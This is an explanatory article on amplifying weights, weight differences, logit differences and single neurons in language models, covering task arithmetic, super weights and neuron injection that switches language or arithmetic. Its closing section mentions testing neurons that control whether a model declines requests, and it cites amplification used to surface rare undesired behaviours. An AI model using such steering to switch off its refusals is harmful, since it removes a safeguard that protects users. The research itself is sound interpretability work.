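# Weight amplification in language models and its reported effects on output

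## What amplifying a weight means

Weight amplification means multiplying one of a language model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it computes), or a change that training made to those weights, by a chosen factor and observing how the generated text changes. Researchers have used it to find out which weights matter, to move a model further in the direction its last round of training took it without more training, and to bring out behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Some closely related methods leave the weights unchanged and multiply something computed from them, such as the output of one neuron or the scores for possible next words.

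A larger factor may strengthen the same effect, produce a different one, or produce gibberish, and it is hard to predict which. Much depends on what the researcher multiplies.

### From weights to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. A sampling program then draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

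Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this design works. An embedding step first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks take their input from the running vector, called the residual stream, and add their output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream therefore equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits.

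Most of the weights are in the matrices inside these blocks. A feed-forward block has thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per token, called its activation. A matrix called the down-projection maps these activations back into the residual stream. Each neuron has one column in that matrix, and it adds that column, multiplied by its activation, to the stream.

A normalization step rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before a block uses it. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026), a study of single neurons, states that normalization "discards magnitude and keeps direction". This greatly affects what amplification does, as the arithmetic below shows.

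Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on narrower examples or rewards. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and changes them, often only slightly. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it gives the weight difference, which has one entry for every weight in the model.

### Four operations

The simplest operation is to scale an existing weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) multiplied a handful of unusually influential weights by factors from 0.0 to 3.0. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a factor of 0 removes the weight. No factor gives an earlier version of the model, because scaling multiplies the weight's entire value, not just the change made to it during a stage of training.

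Scaling a weight difference requires two models, one trained from the other. The researcher subtracts the earlier model's weights from the trained model's, multiplies the difference by a chosen factor, and adds the result to the earlier weights. A factor of 0 gives the earlier model, 1 gives the trained model, and anything above 1 moves the weights past the trained model in the same direction.

A researcher can also scale the output of a neuron or a whole block while the model runs. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) asked whether this could switch a model's answer to the prompt "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy". Their method multiplies selected vectors of internal activity by learned factors. They compared it with steering vectors, which are directions added to that activity. On two synthetic tasks, the methods did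 about equally well at switching the answer while leaving other tokens alone, but scaling needed far fewer parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, with one intervention per layer, scaling used 912 parameters and steering vectors used about 1.46 million.

Scaling weights can have the same effect as scaling outputs. For example, tripling every entry in one neuron's down-projection column is exactly equivalent to tripling that neuron's activation, because the neuron's contribution is the product of the two. Liu instead adds a fixed amount of the column, which changes the residual stream even when the neuron's activation is zero and multiplication would do nothing. Liu's theory of when such an addition changes behaviour before it ruins the text is covered with the experiments on single neurons.

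The fourth operation scales the difference between two models' logits without changing the weights or amplifying anything else inside either model. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a research update from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, an earlier model and the trained model process the same text. The procedure adds a multiple of the difference between their logits to the trained model's logits. The effect can still build up over a passage, because each token drawn from the amplified logits becomes part of the text that both models process next.

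### The line between two models

Scaled weight differences came into wide use through Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They named the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained weights a task vector, and treated it as a direction that one can add, subtract or scale. With θ₀ for the earlier weights and θ₁ for the trained ones, the task vector is τ = θ₁ − θ₀, and the family of models along it is

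θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

where λ is the multiplier. Ilharco and colleagues did not derive a good λ from theory. They tried values and kept the one that did best on held-out data.

In their test on text generation, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic generations from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model instead moved the weights in the opposite direction and lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size left both figures unchanged, which is good evidence that the drop in toxicity came from the task vector's direction and not merely from disturbing the weights. Training the model to do worse on the toxic comments also eliminated toxic output, but it raised perplexity above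 ten billion.

Why should moving along a line in a space of billions of weights do anything so orderly? The usual answer is a first-order Taylor expansion, which Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, examine in detail. Let f(x; θ) be the logits for an input x. Near θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. Moving along the line makes θ − θ₀ equal to λτ, so

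f(x; θ(λ)) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + λ·τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

For a given input and pair of models, the term multiplied by λ is constant, so each logit moves away from its earlier value in proportion to λ. Within this approximation, scaling the weight difference by λ gives the same scores as scaling the logit difference by λ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model chooses between only two words, and that the first word's logit minus the second's is −2 in the earlier model and 0 in the trained one. Training moved the gap by 2, so the linear prediction at λ = 2 is a gap of +2. Softmax over two words gives the first one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 12% in the earlier model, 50% in the trained model and 88% in the amplified one. At λ = 3 the gap would be +4 and the probability 98%. Each step adds 2 to the gap, but the probability rises by 38 points, then 38, then 10. A behaviour can therefore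 level off as λ rises even if the logits are still changing linearly.

### Where the straight line bends

The approximation drops every term beyond the first, and those terms grow faster than λ. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, work through the case of a single matrix. Their subject is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers, and their variable is the training step, but the algebra is the same with λ in its place. Amplification changes the matrix, from W₀ to W₀ + λΔW. It also changes the matrix's input, from x₀ to roughly x₀ + λΔx, because the layers below have changed too. Multiplying out gives

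(W₀ + λΔW)(x₀ + λΔx) = W₀x₀ + λ(ΔW·x₀ + W₀·Δx) + λ²·ΔW·Δx

At λ = 2 the middle term doubles and the last one quadruples. At λ = 10 they grow tenfold and a hundredfold. A real model stacks dozens of such products, which brings in higher powers of λ, with normalization, attention and the neurons' nonlinear functions between them. Wang and colleagues found the squared term negligible in a representative layer over the training they studied, but a term that is negligible at λ = 1 can matter a good deal at λ = 10.

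Replacing the straight line in the two-word example with a curve shows the problem. Let the gap be −2 + 2.4λ − 0.4λ², which is also invented. It is still −2 at λ = 0 and 0 at λ = 1, so someone with only the two models could not tell it from the straight line. At λ = 2, the gap is 1.2 instead of 2, and the probability is 77% instead of 88%. The gap peaks at λ = 3 and returns to −2, its value before training, at λ = 6.

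How closely the output follows a straight line seems to depend on the model and on how far its weights have moved. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors between roughly 0.0008 and 0.018 for three language models of 7 to 13 billion weights, on a sentiment task and a coin-flip task. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) describes a more direct test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. For each of 100 factual items, the experimenters moved the weights of one layer along the gradient of the target word's logit and compared the predicted change with the actual one. The two matched closely up to a step size of 0.01, but the prediction became inaccurate for very large steps.

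Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the linear approximation worked less well in CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. When they replaced the fine-tuned networks with their linear approximations and added the task vectors for eight image tasks, average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1% in the smallest model and from 85.1% to 75.2% in the largest. The fine-tuned models had clearly not stayed in the linear regime, yet adding task vectors still worked in them. According to the researchers' analysis, this required each task vector to change the model's output only on its own task's inputs. This separation held best close to the pretrained weights, and interference between tasks grew once the coefficients went above 1. Image classifiers are a loose guide to text generators, but the interference is relevant because amplification also uses coefficients above 1.

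Linearity also depends partly on how developers train the model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning does not automatically end up in the linear regime, but that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep it there. If so, a model trained with a strong penalty should tolerate extrapolation better, at least for modest λ.

### Scaling everything at once

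Amplifying a difference is not the same as turning everything up. Sampling programs have a setting called temperature, T, by which they divide every logit before applying softmax:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Multiplying every logit by k changes each exponent from zᵢ/T to kzᵢ/T, which equals zᵢ/(T/k), so it is equivalent to dividing the temperature by k. For example, tripling the logits at a temperature of 0.9 reproduces the original model at 0.3. In the standard design, the logits are the unembedding matrix times the final vector, so multiplying that whole matrix by k also has the same effect as dividing the temperature by k.

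Uniform scaling keeps the ranking of the tokens and widens any lead the top token already has. In the two-word example, doubling the earlier model's logits changes the gap from −2 to −4 and lowers the first word's probability from 12% to 2%. Doubling the trained model's logits leaves the gap at 0. Only the change from the earlier model to the trained one shows that training favoured the first word.

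The two effects can be confused, though. If a round of training only multiplied every logit by 1.5, extending the logit difference to λ = 2 would give twice the earlier model's logits, which is the same as sampling the earlier model at a lower temperature. Real training does more than rescale logits, but it may rescale them somewhat, so a fair comparison for an amplified model would include the trained model sampled at a lower temperature.

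Inside the model, normalization can wipe out a uniform scaling altogether. Many language models use the version that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced. It divides each entry of a vector a by the root mean square of all n entries, and then multiplies it by a learned gain gᵢ:

āᵢ = gᵢ·aᵢ / RMS(a), where RMS(a) = √((1/n)·Σaᵢ²)

Multiplying the whole vector by a constant multiplies its root mean square by the same constant, so the constant cancels when normalization divides the vector by its root mean square. For example, with gains of 1, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54 and normalizes to (0.85, 1.13), as does (6, 8). Doubling only the first entry gives (6, 4), which normalizes to (1.18, 0.78). Zhang and Sennrich prove that when a matrix's output goes straight into normalization, scaling the whole matrix doesn't change the normalized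 output, but scaling individual weight vectors within it does. The older method in *Layer Normalization* (2016), which also subtracts the mean, has both properties.

In a transformer, the cancellation is complete only at the end of the stack. Doubling the residual stream just before the final normalization does not change the logits. If the stream is doubled halfway up, the next block still gets its usual input, but its output joins a stream twice as large, so every later block counts for half as much relative to what came before. Scaling the output of one block or neuron does not cancel either, because it changes the proportions of the sum and hence its direction. Some models, including Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, also normalize the feed-forward output before it joins the stream. Liu finds that this caps the effect a single neuron can have.

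### Converting the coefficients

Papers on amplification use the same letters for different quantities. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the trained model and adds α times the weight difference, so its α of 0.5 means λ = 1.5. Wang and colleagues start from the earlier checkpoint, so their α or β of 1.5 already means λ = 1.5. Their coefficient can be read in terms of training time. For example, with checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, a prediction for step 900 uses a coefficient of 3.

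*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) defines α differently. The method constructs a weight change from a steering vector, without fine-tuning, and gives it the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) as the matrix it is added to. An α of 0.1 therefore adds a change one tenth the size of the matrix. Because α = 1 does not correspond to a trained model, this α cannot be converted to a scale based on one.

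| Source | What the coefficient scales | As written | On the λ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | Weight difference | θ₀ + λτ | λ |
| Zheng and colleagues | Weight difference, from the trained model | θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) | 1 + α; α of 0.1 to 0.5 gives 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, weights | Weight difference, from the earlier checkpoint | W₀ + β(W₁ − W₀) | β |
| Wang and colleagues, logits | Logit difference, from the earlier checkpoint | l₀ + α(l₁ − l₀) | α, in logits |
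| Goodfire | Logit difference, from the trained model | l₁ + α(l₁ − l₀) | 1 + α, in logits; α of 0.3, 1 and 20 gives 1.3, 2 and 21 |
| Perin and colleagues | Constructed change with the matrix's own norm | W + α·update | Not comparable |
| Yu and colleagues | An existing weight | factor × weight | Not comparable |
| Stoehr and colleagues | A vector of internal activity | h(1 + βα) | Not comparable |
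| Liu | A neuron's output direction, relative to the residual stream | r + t·v | Not comparable |

Even where the conversion is exact, the same multiplier can produce changes of different sizes. A λ of 2 doubles the change made by training, which may be small or large. Goodfire got coherent answers with an α of 20 from a model only 5% of the way through a training run, because its logits had barely moved from those of the starting model. In the same update, Goodfire recommends a smaller α later in the run, as the difference grows.

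## Changing one influential weight

Nearly all of a language model's billions of weights can be changed individually without a noticeable effect. In a paper that first appeared in November 2024, Yu and colleagues described exceptions they called "super weights", individual weights whose removal ruins a model's ability to produce text. Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, has one. Setting it to zero cut the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests from 70.1% to 35.1%, where guessing would score about 30%. Zeroing 7,000 other weights, including some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

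Perplexity shows the damage more directly. To calculate it, a researcher takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that really came next in a text of N tokens, averages the negative logarithms, and raises e to the result:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ log p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. On a sample of Wikipedia text, zeroing the super weight raised Llama-7B's perplexity from 5.7 to 1,211, while zeroing the 7,000 other weights raised it to 6.1.

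### From one weight to a very large activation

Super weights are entries in the down-projection matrix. Each entry connects one neuron to one channel, meaning one position in the residual stream's vector. In Llama-7B the super weight is in the third layer and connects neuron 7003 to channel 3968. The block adds to channel r the sum

y(r) = Σᵢ W(r,i)·aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. This is normally a sum of thousands of small products. In this channel, though, both the weight and the neuron's activation are unusually large, and their product swamps the rest.

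The result is a number far larger than anything else in the stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described such numbers, some of them 100,000 times larger than other activations. They stay nearly the same whatever the input, so they work like a bias, a constant the model always adds. In Llama-2-7B they appear in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Yu and colleagues later located that model's super weight in the row for channel 2533.

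The researchers need only one prompt to find super weights. They look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection contain a spike. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight's input neuron and output channel. They then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the large activations have mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

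Why is the neuron's activation so large to begin with? In most current models it is itself a product:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·h) × (uᵢ·h)

Here h is the block's normalized input, gᵢ and uᵢ are the neuron's two learned vectors, and SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)), which is close to x for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in Llama-2-7B, gᵢ and uᵢ point in nearly the same direction for each of the responsible neurons. Both factors therefore grow together, so the activation grows with the square of the input's component along that direction.

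Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger for massive activations to a single input channel. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, the first token entered the block with a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and magnitudes below 2 in every other channel. The block's output reached magnitudes of around 400. When they fed the block random vectors, moving a vector's largest value into channel 894 produced a massive activation, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not. They analyzed the weights and attributed almost all of this response to one neuron's column in the down-projection.

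Mao and colleagues dispute the earlier explanation's assumption that SiLU(x) is roughly equal to x for the tokens concerned. They found this to be approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. The disagreement matters little for amplification, because under both explanations the spike is proportional to the super weight and rises with the square of the block's input. The normalization step just before the block also contributes to the spike. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that this step's learned gains in Qwen3-4B are largest in channels where the first token is already strong.

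Once the spike is in the residual stream, it stays there until near the end of the model, because the blocks in between usually add amounts hundreds of times smaller. Llama-2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that block 4 creates the spike and block 62 cancels it by adding a similar amount with the opposite sign.

Removing the super weight mainly makes the model more likely to output stopwords, which are common words and punctuation such as "the" and the comma. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without its super weight, the model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Losing the massive activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the original activation, average accuracy rose to about 50%, regaining less than half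 of what the model had lost, so the weight evidently affects other tokens too.

### Turning the weight up

Yu and colleagues scaled super weights by factors from 0 to 3. Accuracy was usually slightly higher at some factor between 1 and 2, and fell outside that range. At the best factor for each model, average accuracy over the seven tests rose by 0.39 percentage points in Llama-7B, 0.10 in Llama-13B, 0.06 in Llama-30B and 0.04 in Mistral-7B.

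These gains are very small, and the selection method inflates them. The experimenters picked each factor because it gave the highest average on the same tests they reported, so some gain was likely even if the scaling did nothing useful. The largest improvement on a test that appears in all four models' results was 1.1 points for Llama-7B on Winogrande, or 14 of 1,267 questions. Other scores fell, including Mistral-7B's, which dropped half a point on a set of harder science questions. In models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the gains ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points. These results are a little more interesting, but compression distorts large weights, so the scaling may partly be correcting rounding errors.

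Normalization offers one reason why increasing the weight has so little effect. In an invented residual vector of 2,048 entries, one entry is 400 and the rest have size 1, which is roughly the scale of the spike in Llama-3.2-1B. With gains of 1, normalization turns the 400 into 45.0 and the others into 0.11. Doubling the spike to 800 changes these values to 45.2 and 0.06. No increase can raise the normalized spike above the square root of 2,048, about 45.3, or lower the others by more than 0.11. Reducing the spike to a quarter, as zeroing the super weight does in Llama-7B, raises the others to 0.41. So the next block's input changes much more when the spike shrinks than when it grows. This applies only to the few tokens that carry a massive activation, and the restoration test suggests that they account for only part of the weight's effect.

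Weakening the spike's influence can help about as much as strengthening it. Shi and colleagues masked some of the channels that attention blocks read after the spike had formed, which changed activations but not weights. This raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's scores on five tests by 0.09 to 0.85 points. The model and the operation differ from those in the scaling test, but if slightly weakening and slightly strengthening the spike's influence both produce small gains, it is hard to treat the spike's size as a simple control for quality.

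### Replication in other models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). They used published coordinates and found a collapse in all five models they tried. The accuracy figures are for ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
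|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold. OLMo-7B's rose even more, but the model still answered most of the questions correctly. Choosing the most likely of four fixed answers is much easier than writing a sentence, and a model can keep some of that ability even when the text it generates is nonsense. The scaling test with factors up to 3 also relied on benchmark accuracy, so it is weak evidence about how amplification affects generated text.

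In five further models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights instead, with no measurable effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B's perplexity was 12.21 before and after, although its largest weights are bigger than OLMo-1B's. They conclude that the damage does not occur in all language models. This conclusion is too strong for the test, because they chose the weights by size and not by the activation spikes that identify super weights. The five models may have super weights elsewhere. The result does show that size alone is a bad way to find them.

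A company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), gives better evidence that some models lack super weights, from a test that did use activation spikes. Wesel examined mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. All of the models had spikes, but zeroing the suspected weights destroyed coherent text only in Qwen3-MoE. Some spikes also appeared with one particular prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 prompts. Spikes are much steadier in OLMo-1B, where Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples they tried.

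The training objective may matter as well as the architecture. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, a model of nearly the same design that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. When they removed each model's strongest activation channel, rather than a single weight, Llama lost 4 points on a small set of arithmetic problems, while LLaDA fell from 83% to zero and answered one question by repeating the word "buy".

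### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues found that fine-tuning only a small set of influential weights, with all the others frozen, reduced OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B to chance on the ARC-Easy questions. OLMo-1B scored 60.65% before training and 25% to 26% after they trained between 100 and 8,192 weights. Also training the neighbouring entries in each matrix, up to 36,864 weights in all, did not help.

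In a control run on OLMo-1B, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same down-projection matrices, excluding the selected ones, raised accuracy to 64.18%. Low-rank adaptation, which trains two small matrices whose product changes every entry of a large one, reached 68.77% on the same matrices. The collapse therefore came from the selected positions, not from training so few weights or from the choice of matrix. The random control is a single run on the smaller model, but the gap of almost 40 points is too large to attribute to chance.

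Subramanian and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that a feedback loop is the cause. The gradient for a down-projection entry is the error in its output channel multiplied by the neuron's activation. When the activation is huge, the gradient is too, and changing the weight alters a spike that every later layer receives.

They call all the selected positions super weights, which is a loose use of the term. The published list has two for OLMo-1B, and only 58 positions produced a largest spike in the 1,000 samples, so even the smallest set of trained weights must have included some that are merely large. It remains unknown whether training only the two listed weights would also ruin the model. Training changed the selected weights by 8% on average and by 31% at most, and scaling a super weight by similar proportions did no such harm in the Llama and Mistral models. The damage may therefore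 come more from many large weights changing by different amounts than from a change in any one of them.

### Why an important weight can be a poor control

Removing a weight compares the model at factors of 0 and 1, but using the weight to control output depends on the effects of factors near 1 and above. Pretraining adjusts each weight to reduce the model's prediction error, so in a well-trained model, a small change to any one weight should make little difference to the average error. The error can still rise greatly as the factor approaches zero. This fits the scaling results, where the best factors raised the score by a fraction of a point and the worst lowered it by about 35 points.

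A useful control must also change one thing about the text and leave the rest alone. A super weight feeds a spike that is nearly identical for every prompt, and its known effect on the output, fewer stopwords and more content words, isn't specific to any topic or tone. It also writes to only one channel of the residual stream, whereas a neuron's full column writes to all of them and so has more scope for a specific effect, at least until it is amplified enough to make the text collapse.

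The model may not need that particular weight. In a small test on a laptop, an independent researcher zeroed one of OLMo-1B's two super weights, which raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then froze the model and trained only a correction to the matrix row that had contained the weight. After 400 training steps, perplexity fell to 25.2, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan instead of in the ocean. The correction was spread over many entries of the row instead of just restoring the old value, and keeping only the 16 largest entries made it much less effective. This is one run on one model, but it suggests that other neurons writing to the same channel can largely compensate for the missing weight.

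## Turning up a single neuron

Multiplying a whole column of the down-projection matrix changes what one neuron adds to every channel of the residual stream. Let v be the column and a the neuron's activation for some token. The neuron normally adds a·v to the stream. If every weight in the column is k times as large, it adds k·a·v, so the stream changes by

k·a·v − a·v = (k − 1)·a·v

Doubling a neuron's output column v adds one more a·v to the residual stream, where a is the neuron's activation. In most current models a can be negative, and then a larger scaling factor k pushes the stream further along −v. The push varies from token to token because a does.

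Most single-neuron experiments instead use injection, which adds t·v to the stream, where t is a fixed number. Unlike multiplication, injection also affects tokens on which the neuron is inactive. For any one token, the two methods are equivalent when t = (k − 1)·a, provided the block's output is added to the stream without another normalization step.

### Dose, trigger and ceiling

The same t may do nothing in one layer and wreck the text in another, because columns differ in length and the residual stream gets longer with depth. Liu therefore measures t against a "coherence budget", B:

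B = ‖r‖/‖v‖ and g = t/B

Here r is the residual stream and the double bars denote a vector's length. The dose g is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the stream, so at g = 1 the two are equally long. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses an equivalent ratio in experiments that steer models from English to Chinese, because the same strength setting produced very different changes across layers and models.

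Normalization removes the stream's length before the next block reads it, so what matters is its direction. Liu describes this by the stream's alignment with v, which is the cosine of the angle between them. An alignment of 0 means they are perpendicular, and 1 means they point the same way. In a space of thousands of dimensions, v usually starts out almost perpendicular to r. The altered stream is then the long side of a right triangle whose other sides are ‖r‖ and t‖v‖, and its alignment with v is

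t‖v‖/√(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²) = g/√(1 + g²)

A dose of 0.1 gives an alignment of 0.10, a dose of 1 gives 0.71, and a dose of 10 gives 0.995. At a dose of 10, later blocks receive nearly the same direction whatever the prompt. Liu's measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places, which confirms the geometry but does not show what happens to the text.

According to Liu, a neuron gives coherent control only if its trigger lies below its ceiling. The trigger is the point on the alignment scale where the behaviour flips, for example from English to Chinese, and the ceiling is the point where the text collapses into repetition or scrambled words. Liu acknowledges that, stated this way, the rule is close to a definition. It is useful only if someone can work out both points before trying the intervention.

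The ceiling is the easier of the two to estimate. Liu injected 24 randomly chosen neurons in each of six models at increasing doses, and later added Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Liu counted a model as collapsed when fewer than 30% of the two-word sequences in its output were distinct. The average dose at which a model collapsed is its collapse coefficient, and putting this into the alignment formula gives a ceiling.

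| Model | Collapse coefficient | Ceiling | Variation in collapse t explained by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 74% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 97% |

Suppose a behaviour flips at an alignment of 0.30, which is typical of the language and arithmetic switches described below. Solving the formula for g gives a dose of 0.30/√(1 − 0.30²), or 0.31. With a collapse coefficient of 1.5, the ceiling is 1.5/√(1 + 1.5²), or 0.83. After the behaviour flips, the experimenter can raise the dose almost fivefold before the text collapses. With Gemma-3's coefficient of 0.31, the ceiling is 0.31/√(1 + 0.31²), or 0.296. The text collapses just before the behaviour would flip, so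 no dose can flip the behaviour and keep the text coherent.

A gap of 0.004 is much too small to be conclusive for Gemma-3, especially as the trigger of 0.30 comes from Qwen and Llama models. Two other measurements are stronger evidence. The ceilings Liu observed for two further Gemma neurons were 0.22 and 0.09, well below 0.30. Gemma-3's extra normalization step also limits each neuron. When Liu forced the activations of four neurons to values as high as 80, alignment never exceeded 0.19. The same limit would apply to multiplying a column, so doing so should neither flip the behaviour nor ruin the text.

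According to Liu, Gemma-3 collapses at such a small dose because almost all of the stream's length lies in one dimension. For example, an invented stream with one entry of 100 and 2,500 entries of 0.5 has a length of about 103, but only 25 without the large entry. A dose of 0.31 adds a vector of length 32, which is enough to drown out everything except the large entry. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single fragile model. Phi-3.5-mini's stream is also fairly concentrated, yet its coefficient is an ordinary 1.38.

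A neuron's contribution usually has to be multiplied by a large factor to reach the trigger. If its normal contribution is 2% as long as the stream, doubling it adds a dose of only 0.02. Reaching an alignment of 0.30 would take a factor of about 16, and would work only on tokens where the neuron is that active. The 2% is hypothetical, but Liu found that even neurons that can control a behaviour normally contribute little along their own direction.

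### Switching language and arithmetic

Turning up neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B can switch the model's output from English to Chinese. With a suitable dose, Liu got Chinese answers to all 12 English test prompts, including "What is a computer?" The switch still happened when Liu instructed the model to answer only in English. The trigger was 0.32 and the ceiling was 0.84. Ten other neurons from the same layer, chosen to have similar budgets, never caused a switch.

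Near the trigger, the model takes longer to switch to Chinese. At an alignment of 0.28, it had switched on half of the prompts by the first token, but at 0.20 this took 96 tokens. The measured trigger therefore depends partly on how much text the experimenter generates. At the ceiling, the model still wrote in Chinese but repeated itself, so a test that only checked for Chinese characters would have counted this output as a success.

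In Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying neuron 13312 in layer 19 turns addition into multiplication. Given "3 + 4 =", the model wrote "3 × 4 = 12". This effect began at an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4, and the ceiling was again 0.84. Liu tried 13 doses and never saw a product within the first six tokens. It took eight tokens at any dose because the model has to write out the multiplication problem before the answer. Ten similar neurons from the same layer did not have this effect.

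Both neurons exert control along −v, and injecting +v does not produce the switch. Multiplying the column by a factor above 1 would push the stream toward −v only on tokens where the neuron's activation is negative. On tokens where the activation is positive, the factor would have to be negative. The two clearest examples of single-neuron control are therefore evidence about the directions these neurons write in, and only indirect evidence about turning the neurons up.

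Other behaviours have different triggers or no known neuron. Neuron 3742 in layer 8 of Qwen3.5-2B, which has a trigger of about 0.6, makes the model call simple sums, such as 46 + 84, "mathematically impossible". Liu tested 1,200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by generating text and screened 57,344 by their effect on the first token's logits, but found none that reliably turned prose answers into JSON, a structured data format. Some made the model write an opening brace, but none produced valid JSON on most prompts. A search of 1,200 neurons for one that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed.

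The two usual ways of finding important neurons would both have missed these controls. In a pool of 61 neurons, a gradient-based ranking put the arithmetic neuron last. The gradient measures only the first-order effect of a tiny change, which was close to zero here, while the switch depends on higher-order terms that matter at larger doses. When Liu instead ranked 200 neurons by curvature, the top-ranked ones did not change the arithmetic.

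Removing neurons can also fail to change the output. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) zeroed up to 200 neurons that responded strongly to the language of the prompt, but the model did not change language. They then added a direction computed from the output weights for common English and Chinese tokens, and this switched Qwen3-4B to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. The method worked in only 3 of the 19 models they tried. Language choice can therefore be easy to steer through a direction even when removing the neurons associated with it has no effect. The reverse is true of a super weight, which is vital to the model but hard to steer with.

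### Predicting the outcome in advance

Liu tested the account on 15 more neurons in five models, committing to each prediction before injecting anything. All 15 neurons were candidates for controlling whether a model declines a request. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers.

An error of 0.14 in the predicted ceiling can mean a large error in the predicted collapse dose, because the alignment scale compresses high doses. If the predicted ceiling is 0.83, the predicted collapse dose is 1.5. A true ceiling of 0.69 would mean collapse at a dose of 0.95, and a true ceiling of 0.97 would mean collapse at 4.0. An experimenter who relied on the prediction could overshoot badly or stop far too early.

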